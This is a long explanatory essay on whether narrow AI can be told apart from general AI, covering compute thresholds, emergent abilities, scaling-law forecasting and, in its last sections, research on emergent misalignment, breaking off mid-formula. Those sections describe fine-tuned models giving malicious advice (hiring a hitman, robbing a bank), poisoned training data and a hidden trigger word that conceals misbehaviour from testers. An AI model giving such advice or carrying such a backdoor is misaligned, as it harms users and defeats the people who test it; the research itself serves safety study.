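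"Attention Is All You Need" reported that the large transformer scored 28.4 for translating English to German and 41.8 for English to French on BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's output matches human translations. Both scores were better than those of any earlier system in the comparison. The paper also tested the design on analysing the grammar of English sentences, and concluded that it generalised well to other tasks. An inspector who had read only the 2017 papers might reasonably have judged AlphaZero to be the more general method, since it had mastered three very different games.

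### The compute comparison

Vaswani and colleagues estimated that training the large transformer took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. They put the strongest earlier English–French system, a combination of several networks, at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The transformer scored slightly higher with about a fiftieth of the compute, so anyone watching for unusually large training runs had even less reason to notice it than its rivals.

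One draft treaty would begin monitoring at 10²² FLOP, and the European Union places its heavier duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Training the large transformer took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is about 1/435 of the first threshold and 1/435,000 of the second.

AlphaGo Zero's training compute is harder to establish, because Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, has published two very different figures. One of its tables lists 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) puts the figure above 10²³ FLOP, more than 150 times as high.

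The two figures probably differ because only the higher one includes self-play. In the 40-day run, DeepMind updated the network 3.1 million times, on 2,048 positions each time, or about 6.3 billion positions. Evaluating one position with the larger network takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ operations (80 layers, each applying 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 weights at 361 points on the board, with two operations per weight). Training on a position takes roughly three times as many operations as evaluating it, so the updates took about 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is exactly the lower figure. If each of the 29 million self-play games lasted about 200 moves and each move took 1,600 evaluations, playing them required about 3 × 10²³ FLOP more. AlphaZero's hardware also suggests that self-play used most of the computation, since DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate games and 64 to train the networks.

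| System | Trained to | Training compute in FLOP | Compared with 10²² | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformer, 2017 | Translate | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 435 times below | Vaswani and colleagues |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017, lower figure | Play Go | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | 15 times below | Epoch AI |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017, higher figure | Play Go | Above 10²³ | More than 10 times above | Rahman and colleagues |
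| GPT-3, 2020 | Predict the next token | 3.1 × 10²³ | 31 times above | Epoch AI |

The higher figure better reflects the compute needed to create the program, because without the games it would have had nothing to learn from. By that figure, a 10²² threshold would have covered AlphaGo Zero but not the transformer. Even a 10²³ threshold would have worked badly for a while. The first two models that Rahman and colleagues found above it were Go programs, AlphaGo Zero and a close relative, and no language model joined them until 2020. By April 2024 the list had grown to 81 models, including 69 language models but no more game-playing programs.

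*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a calculation that GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute to train as AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero could play Go, while GPT-3, the language model that first showed most people what this line of research could do, could attempt almost any task that someone could put into writing. An inspector could not have told from the two compute totals which system was the more general one.

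Supporters of compute thresholds have a good argument for regulating training runs rather than publications. The transformer of 2017 was a harmless translation program that regulators had no need to stop. The systems that worry people came from training transformers with far more compute, and GPT-3 would have crossed a threshold of 10²² operations before it finished training. But by 2020 the design had been public for three years. A ban that took effect only then would have come too late to keep the method from spreading, so it would have had to rely on measuring everyone's compute.

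A fixed compute threshold also catches less over time, because algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the roboticist Eric Jang said that KataGo, an open-source project, had by 2020 cut the compute needed to train a very strong Go program from scratch by a factor of 40. The same reduction would bring a training run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP down to about 8 × 10²¹, below the monitoring threshold.

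### From translation to next-word prediction

OpenAI kept the half of the transformer that generates text and trained it on a single task, predicting the next token. The loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Although this task is in a sense narrow, a model that can multiply will do better at predicting what follows "17 × 6 =", and one that can translate some French will do better on a page that gives a French phrase and then its English meaning. Ordinary text contains thousands of such tasks, and getting better at any of them lowers the same loss.

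OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019. The team had written in advance that a language model might learn to perform tasks without examples made for the purpose, so they were looking for some breadth, but its ability to translate still surprised them. They had removed non-English web pages from the training text, yet the model could translate French into English, though badly. It had apparently learned from scraps of French left in the English pages. A developer who has filtered out the training material for a skill would normally feel justified in telling an inspector that the model won't have that skill.

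*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier language model that used all its parameters for every token. OpenAI's researchers tested it on new tasks without training it further. They gave it a description of the task, or a few worked examples followed by a new case, and it continued the text. Researchers had usually retrained a model on thousands of examples of each task, and GPT-3 sometimes came close to the best systems made that way.

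OpenAI's researchers expected larger models to perform better, and on average they did, but the researchers could say much less about which tasks would improve. GPT-3 still struggled with some of the tests, while people had difficulty telling its imitation news articles from real ones. In 2020 OpenAI could have given an inspector a fairly good forecast of the model's loss but a poor one of what it would be able to do. Later experiments directly examined whether anyone could have predicted particular abilities from smaller models.

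### How reinforcement learning came back

Reinforcement learning, which had been central to the game-playing research, also proved useful for language models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. OpenAI said little about the method, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model of the same kind and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

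DeepSeek produced an experimental model called R1-Zero by further training V3, its language model of 671 billion parameters. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include R1, explains that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without showing the model any worked solutions. The reward came from fixed rules. A program compared the model's final answers to mathematics problems with the correct ones, and ran the code it wrote for programming problems. The model also received a reward for putting its reasoning in the required format.

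The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training compares them with one another. Suppose it writes 16 answers and 4 are correct. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to their advantages.

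R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during training. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports both figures, along with a score of 86.7 per cent when the testers took the most common of many answers to each problem.

R1's training closely resembles AlphaGo Zero's, since in both cases the reward comes from a fixed rule and not from anyone's opinion. But AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first game, because a game of Go between two random players still has a winner. A network that produces random text will practically never solve a competition problem, so all its answers get zero reward, every advantage is zero, and it learns nothing. DeepSeek's method needed a model that already solved some of the problems, and V3 could do that because it had learned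 from human writing. An observer who had followed only game playing or only language modelling would therefore have missed part of what made R1 possible.

The extra training was also cheap. DeepSeek later put its cost at about $294,000, compared with nearly $6 million for the final training run of the base model. If compute was roughly in proportion, the extra training added about 5 per cent to the total, and a regulator relying on a compute threshold would hardly have noticed the step that more than quadrupled the mathematics score.

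A ban on reinforcement learning would have worked little better, because a developer who obeyed it could still have gained much of the ability by training on the output of a model whose developer had not. DeepSeek trained smaller models from other companies to imitate R1's written reasoning. These models improved more this way than when DeepSeek applied the same reinforcement learning to them directly, and two of them beat OpenAI's o1-mini on mathematics and coding tasks.

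### How far the gains carry

DeepSeek's own results suggest that training R1 on mathematics and code also improved it somewhat at other tasks. R1 did better than V3 on broad tests of knowledge, mostly because of gains on science and mathematics questions, and it did well at answering questions about long documents. If the training had improved only mathematics and code, R1 would be closer than it seems to a specialist like AlphaZero.

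However, these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the narrow training. R1-Zero's output mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek built the released model with several further stages of training, any of which could have improved the broader scores. These included training on about 800,000 examples, some unrelated to reasoning, and a last round of reinforcement learning on all kinds of requests, in which a neural network trained to predict people's preferences provided part of the score.

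Huan and colleagues (2025) separated the causes better. They tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics did not carry the gains over to other fields. Then they trained copies of one model on mathematics alone, using different methods. The copies trained with reinforcement learning improved in other fields too, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities. Whether gains transfer therefore depends on how the developer does the narrow training, which makes it hard to judge a project by its subject matter.

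Yue and colleagues (2025) questioned whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Reasoning models did better with only a few attempts, but with enough attempts the base models caught up and often overtook them. On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly made the models reliable at things they could already do occasionally, whereas AlphaGo Zero found moves that humans had never taught it. Reliability still matters for a ban, because an agent that succeeds only occasionally is useless for a task that needs 50 correct steps in a row, and making it succeed nearly every time may make it dangerous.

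By 2026 general-purpose models could also do things the game programs could not. GPT-6 Astra had to work out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games itself, whereas AlphaZero was given the rules and had to be trained separately for each game. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of Astra's ability came from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, because AI companies rarely publish a full list of what they train on.

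### Who saw it coming

A historian can pick out the transformer from the research of 2017 because its later success is known. An official asked that year to find the design that mattered would have had to choose among many with respectable results. If next-word prediction had stopped improving at the size of GPT-2, the transformer would probably now be seen as a useful translation method, and the same facts about its early years would seem to show that narrow tools are easy to recognise. We can therefore learn very little from one such history about how often forecasts fail.

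Some people did expect language prediction to lead to general systems. In 2006 the AI theorist Marcus Hutter set up a prize for compressing a sample of Wikipedia, because he believed that compressing text well was closely related to intelligence. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token that was given probability p, so a token predicted at one in two takes 1 bit and one predicted at one in 64 takes 6. Better predictions therefore make shorter files. OpenAI later trained its models to reduce the same quantity, apart from the base of the logarithm. Hutter's reasoning explained why a text predictor might become general, but it gave no way to tell when that would happen, how large the predictor would have to be, or whether anyone could build it with the methods of the day.

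There was also experimental evidence. In April 2017, two months before the transformer paper, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI reported on a recurrent network that they had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One unit tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, although they had not trained the network to do this. Radford and Sutskever went on to work on GPT-3. They had relied on a training task and a small, odd result, rather than on the amount of compute or any test of general intelligence. Because the network was not a transformer, a rule that singled out that design would not have covered the experiment that best indicated what was coming.

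Yudkowsky, who had thought about the question for longer than most, later wrote that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than he had described to Hanson. An official who consulted him, Hanson and the team at OpenAI in 2017 would have received conflicting answers, and no evidence available at the time would have shown which to believe.

By 2019, an official could have told the two lines of research apart with a more modest check, by asking whether each system's scope was predictable. Anthony Aguirre later suggested defining narrow AI this way. DeepMind could have correctly promised that AlphaZero's chess version would only ever play chess, but OpenAI could not have made a similar promise about GPT-2, because the model had learned some French from training text that was supposed to contain no French.

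## Experiments on whether new abilities can be predicted from smaller models

Before training GPT-3, OpenAI could have forecast its loss much better than its abilities. Researchers have since tried to improve forecasts of abilities. If a developer could train a few small models and use them to predict what a large one will be able to do, an inspector could judge the project before the large training run began.

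### Why the loss is predictable and an ability may not be

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small training runs, that forecasts the loss of a larger one. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form:

L(C) = c / C^γ + h

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, and h is the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove. Developers find c, γ and h by training models of several sizes. For example, if h is 1.7, γ is 0.15 and the first term is 0.45 at 10²² FLOP, the loss is 2.15. Ten times as much compute multiplies the first term by 10^−0.15, or about 0.71, so the loss falls to 2.02 at 10²³ FLOP and 1.93 at 10²⁴. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the one before, but developers can calculate the reduction in advance.

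Real models follow such curves closely over several orders of magnitude, as Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic describe in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They think this is one reason companies invest in large models, since investors can see roughly what their money will buy. But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any one task is a tiny part of it. They compare predicting performance on one task to forecasting a single day's weather, which is harder than forecasting a seasonal average.

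Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model's loss on those tokens drops from 2.3 (the loss from guessing among ten digits) to 0.1. The model has learned to add, but its overall loss has fallen by only 0.000022, which is too little to notice on a scaling curve.

Ganguli and colleagues' clearest example is three-digit addition by the GPT-3 family. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of the sums right. The model with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Someone who had tested only the small models would probably have concluded that language models can't add.

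### Abilities found only in larger models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected many cases like this. They call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and they add that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph, performance stays near the level of guessing as models grow and then rises well above it. Their list gives the scale at which each ability first appeared, including these:

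| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, with training in writing out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
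| Judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last row comes from a test called Word in Context, on which even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that the cause was its architecture or training it only to predict the next token. They suggested training a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3, with about eight times as much compute, and it scored well above chance. If an official had asked GPT-3's developers in 2020 whether just making it bigger would give it this ability, they might well have said no.

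The table also shows that the amount of compute needed for a given ability can vary. Training a model to write out its intermediate steps began to help with eight-digit sums at 8.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Without such training, GPT-3 needed about 3,500 times as much compute for shorter sums. Wei and colleagues also list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while larger models trained with more compute had not. They suggest better training data as one possible reason.

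Experiments on small models can even suggest the opposite of what happens in larger ones. In one study that Wei and colleagues cite, training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only models trained with around 10²³ FLOP. A laboratory that had tried the method only on its small models would have had good reason to drop it. Another group soon got a similar benefit in a model with 11 billion parameters and a different architecture.

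### Whether the jumps come from the marking

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) at Stanford University argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came instead from how researchers scored the answers. If only perfect answers count, a model's score may stay near zero and then rise sharply, even though the model is improving smoothly at choosing each token.

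If the loss on a token is ℓ, the model gives the correct token a probability of p = e^−ℓ. If an answer needs n correct tokens and errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole answer right is about pⁿ. Errors aren't really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves. For an answer of 20 tokens it gives:

| Accuracy on each token | Loss on each token | Expected number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
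|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 82% |

A small test makes the jump look larger than it is. The first model in the table is more likely than not to get every question wrong on a 50-question test, so a researcher might record its accuracy as zero and conclude that it lacks the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on the GPT-3 family of models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, performance improved steadily with model size instead of jumping. Even the smallest models did better than chance when the researchers still required perfect answers but used many more questions.

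"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that two metrics accounted for over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model's top choice is correct. The figure would mean less if most of the tests used those two metrics. As a more direct check, the paper rescored the answers of Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. LaMDA's jumps on the rescored tasks disappeared.

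In a final experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues trained small networks to reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then made a new ability seem to appear suddenly by counting an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen cutoff.

These experiments make a strong case that GPT-3's ability to add developed gradually. They also suggest that the safeguard of testing copies of a model during training could be improved by measuring the probability the model gives each correct token, as well as counting perfect answers. These probabilities may give some warning of an ability that the count of perfect answers may not show until it is almost fully developed.

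But people often need the whole answer to be right. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person, and a program with one wrong token may not run. Someone who uses a model for arithmetic or to cause harm will still find that the small one nearly always fails and the large one usually succeeds. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, therefore went too far when it introduced the work by suggesting that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable new abilities.

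A smooth curve for per-token accuracy also helps a forecaster less than it seems to, because small errors in the forecast grow over long answers. If a developer forecasts a per-token accuracy of 0.95 and it turns out to be 0.97, the model will get 54 per cent of 20-token answers right instead of the expected 36 per cent. For 200-token answers, raising per-token accuracy from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the share of correct answers from 13 per cent to 82 per cent.

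### Jumps that remain

Some jumps also appear in continuous metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested their own models on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. They found that the probability of the correct answer, a continuous measure, also stayed flat at first and then began to rise. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) saw the same pattern on MMLU and on a test of common sense. Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed for this by saying only that some claimed abilities were mirages. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous metrics and inside models during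 training.

Another criticism is that the abilities are less new than they look. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute them to a combination of memory, knowledge of language, and skill at learning a task from examples in the prompt. If they are right, forecasting how well a model learns from examples might help predict its performance on many tasks. But a regulator would care little whether a model designed a weapon through a new ability or through an old one applied to a good prompt.

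*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) shows that multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. For example, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the most probable wrong answer 0.01, while a larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability that the small model did, but it gets wrong a question that the small model got right.

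On a set of school science questions called ARC Challenge, the log probability of the right answer rose closely with compute for about 90 per cent of questions (a correlation above 0.75). That share fell to 40 per cent when the metric compared the right answer with the wrong ones, and fell further when it counted only whether the model chose correctly. Switching to the Brier score, a smoother metric, did not restore the correlation. So a smoother metric does not always make an ability predictable, contrary to what the 2023 paper might suggest.

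### Forecasting from the loss

One way to forecast an ability is to find the loss at which it appears and then use a scaling law to estimate when a model will reach that loss. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On 12 tests, models with the same loss performed about equally well whatever their size. On MMLU, C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to rise.

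Du and colleagues found that threshold by training models past it, so a regulator could use it to stop a developer at a loss of 2.3 only after other models had already crossed it. The number also applies only to their text and their way of dividing it into tokens, because a loss of 2.2 on one body of text may correspond to much more ability than the same loss on another. Companies also change their mixture of training data frequently, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have similar abilities, even with different architectures, provided that mixture stays fixed.

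Snell and colleagues looked for a way to find the threshold before any model had crossed it. They used copies of an open model with 3 billion parameters, saved at intervals during training, which did no better than guessing at the tasks. They fine-tuned each copy, meaning that they trained it further on examples of one task. The fine-tuned copies began to succeed at a higher loss than ordinary models would, and more examples raised that loss further. They described the pattern with the formula

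E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is the loss at which the model starts to succeed, and k, α and C are constants (this C is not compute). Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning. They then checked the forecast against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters that had already acquired the ability.

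On all four tasks the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss, and many of the errors were much smaller. Even a small difference in loss can matter, because loss falls slowly as compute increases. On the illustrative scaling law above, a difference of 0.1 near 10²² FLOP corresponds to about five times as much compute.

"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" found that the amount of warning depended on the task. Success on MMLU could be forecast from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model that succeeded. The figure was 3.9 for school mathematics, 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 for common sense. PaLM used about eight times the compute of GPT-3, so even a factor of 4.3 would have been too small to forecast from one to the other. OpenAI had forecast some of GPT-4's results from models with a thousandth of the compute, but on tasks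 that the smaller models could already partly do.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast about APPS, a hard programming test on which Meta's Llama 2 models scored between 0.04 and 0.16 per cent. They expected a model trained the same way to start succeeding at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has checked this, because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion.

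### Forecasting from many public models

Training a series of models is expensive, so Ruan and colleagues used models that others had already released. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard tests. Three numbers per model accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation in those scores, and the first, a sort of general ability, accounted for nearly 80 per cent alone. Within a family, these numbers rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, but families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute.

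Ruan and colleagues then fitted S-shaped curves that predict a model's score on a harder task from the three numbers. They fitted the curves on 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones, but set a lower cutoff between the two groups for arithmetic because too many of the weaker models already had nearly perfect scores. The curves forecast the stronger models' scores well on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Forecasts from compute alone were much worse, because the same amount of compute produces different abilities in different model families.

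The researchers also published their formulas before newer models came out, which makes it harder to choose a curve that only fits the past. The forecasts held up on later models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. In another test, the scores of models weaker than GPT-3.5 were enough to predict how well GPT-4 would act as an agent. But that prediction also used GPT-4's scores on ordinary tests, so someone had to train GPT-4 first. To forecast how a model will perform before training it, a developer needs several earlier models from the same family.

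Later results are mixed. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that performance closely followed a straight-line scaling law in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. However, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposed a law that predicts test scores directly from training budget. The law is based on 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and covers twelve common tests.

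One answer to Lourie and colleagues is to stop assuming that the curve has a simple shape. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which Lourie and both colleagues also worked on, does this by training a neural network to continue a model's performance curve. Over 66 tasks, the network's average error in forecasting accuracy was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped law. It also worked on model families and tasks it had not been trained on.

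This is an impressive result, but a regulator would want to see the worst errors as well as the average. A method that was wrong by one point on 65 tasks and by 66 points on a 66th would also have an average error of about 2, and that 66th task could be helping someone make a pathogen.

Other researchers look inside the model for early signs of new abilities. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) forecasts when a language model will develop induction heads, which are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The forecasts include a range of likely times and a measured rate of false alarms, and they passed a test whose terms the researchers had set in advance. Inspectors would need this kind of evidence, but the researchers already knew which ability to look for, and copying a pattern is much simpler than planning a cyberattack.

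### Abilities nobody listed and methods nobody has tried

All of these methods need a named task and a way to score it. A developer could use them to tell an inspector how well a planned model will probably do at mathematics, but not to list everything it will be able to do. Ganguli and colleagues point out that even after a model is in use, people may not discover an ability until someone happens to type in the right request. The makers of the game AI Dungeon had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found they could get it to talk about any subject.

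Ruan and colleagues' three numbers offer some help. If most abilities rise and fall together, a model that scores much higher than its predecessors on ordinary tests will probably also be better at things nobody has tested. An inspector could treat a large forecast rise in general ability as a warning without knowing what it will lead to. But the pattern comes from eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, language and programming. It is little help in predicting whether a model will deceive its users, for example, because none of the tests measures that. It also doesn't show which untested abilities would be dangerous.

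The effects of new methods are even harder to predict. Snell and colleagues warn that their forecasts may not carry over to models with a different architecture, or to models trained to imitate other models. Ruan and colleagues forecast the gain that larger models would get from writing out their reasoning, but they could do so only because other researchers had already invented the technique and it could be tried on weaker models.

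Changes made after the main training run alone can make a forecast wrong. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that such changes can make models with similar training compute differ widely in performance. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, for example, greatly improved its model at mathematics with little extra compute. A scaling law fitted to DeepSeek's earlier models would have been based on no data about that step. To forecast its effect, DeepSeek would have had to try it on smaller models first, and a ban on developing the method would presumably have made those experiments illegal too.

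## Narrow training that changed a model's behaviour everywhere

Developers use smaller models to forecast how well a planned model will do a task. They also have to predict how an existing model will behave after a little more training, and they can be badly wrong. In 2025 researchers reported that after they trained general-purpose models to write insecure code, the models began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

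The researchers fine-tuned finished models. Fine-tuning often uses a few thousand requests paired with the desired replies, and companies do it routinely, for instance to make a model answer in the style of their help desk. The loss measures only how well the model reproduces those replies. But the same parameters also produce the model's replies to everything else, and the loss does not penalise changes to those other replies.

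### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer did not mention. One request was for a function that copies a file, and the code in the answer also let every user of the computer alter the copy. The researchers called the result emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. They had released their first results as a preprint in February 2025.

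On new programming requests, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as expected. The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband consider hiring a hitman, and that a bored user try expired medicines from the bathroom cabinet. About 20 per cent of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 but close to zero for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. A developer who had first tried the dataset on GPT-4o-mini would therefore have seen almost no misalignment.

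These percentages depend on how the researchers marked the answers. They had GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, counted scores below 30 as misaligned, and discarded answers rated incoherent on a separate score. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a referee objected to the AI judge and to the small number of questions. On 48 further questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was around 3 per cent or less for every model except GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues replied with much higher results for GPT-4.1 on the same questions. They also argued that the exact rate mattered little, because a model that tells users to kill themselves is a serious problem even if it does so only a few per cent of the time. That is a good argument for anyone deciding whether to release a model, but it doesn't show how broadly the model's behaviour changed.

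The early results from small open models were weak and often incoherent. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that replacing the insecure code with bad medical, financial and sporting advice raised misalignment from 6 to 40 per cent and coherence from 69 to 99 per cent. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. A critic discussing the paper objected that the misalignment was not broad, because it had spread only from one kind of open-ended advice to another. That criticism applies less to the insecure code, because writing code is very different from giving marriage advice.

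Later replications have had mixed results. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models and found consistent misalignment in only two, with the effect concentrated in the largest. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that the usual scoring method found misalignment even in a small model fine-tuned on harmless data. Some published rates are therefore probably too high, but the GPT-4o result is more reliable because Betley and colleagues compared it with models they had fine-tuned on harmless code.

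### What the control groups showed

For comparison, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on very similar requests answered with secure code. These models did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the misalignment. Another group of models learned to comply with harmful requests, but they did not give malicious answers to innocent questions. The insecure-code models, by contrast, usually still refused openly harmful requests.

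The most informative control used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for a security flaw, for example to show to a computer security class. Models trained on this dataset did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues concluded that the effect of the training depended on the intent the answers implied, as well as on their content. Because the answers were identical, an inspector could tell the harmful dataset from the harmless one only by reading the requests.

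In another experiment, the researchers trained a model only on number sequences. They generated the sequences with a model instructed to be evil, then deleted the instruction from the training data. Many of the numbers had bad associations, such as 666. The trained model misbehaved most when the test questions had the same form as the training examples. Asking for answers as Python code raised the rate of misaligned answers in every insecure-code model, including some that had passed the plain questions. The researchers could also train a model to misbehave only when a particular word appeared in the request, and a tester who did not know the word would have been unlikely to notice.

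### Whether researchers expected the result

Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They also asked other people to predict it, without revealing that they already had the result. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who supervised the project, calls this "a little survey" and says that people did not expect the finding. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* refers to a pre-registered survey, in which the researchers recorded their plan before collecting answers, and says that the experts surveyed failed to predict the effect.

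The survey is unusually direct evidence about foresight, because respondents made their predictions before they knew the outcome. But Evans didn't report how many people responded or how large their errors were. The researchers also chose to ask about this experiment because its result had surprised them. Measuring how often experts mispredict the effects of fine-tuning would require asking them about many ordinary training runs as well, and they would probably do much better on most of those.

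After publication, the result looked more obvious to some people. One referee first called the observation novel but later argued that it was not surprising, because earlier work had traced a model's refusals to a single direction in its internal activity. Training on a narrow dataset might therefore have simply switched refusal off. But the models trained to comply with harmful requests lost their refusals without becoming malicious, which counts against this explanation.

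Prediction may improve now that researchers know what to look for. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning, and found that they could use it to predict how aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. An inspector could in principle use such a method before approving a training run, but only for kinds of misbehaviour that someone had thought to ask about.

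### The persona explanation

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct advice did not. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Wrong answers written by people had a weaker effect, which appeared mainly in models that had also become slightly incoherent.

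The researchers also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model received only a score for each answer and had no malicious text to copy, but it still became misaligned. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the training had drawn on something already present in the model.

To look for it, they used a sparse autoencoder. At each token, a layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, h. The autoencoder is a second network that approximates h as a sum of fixed directions,

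h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

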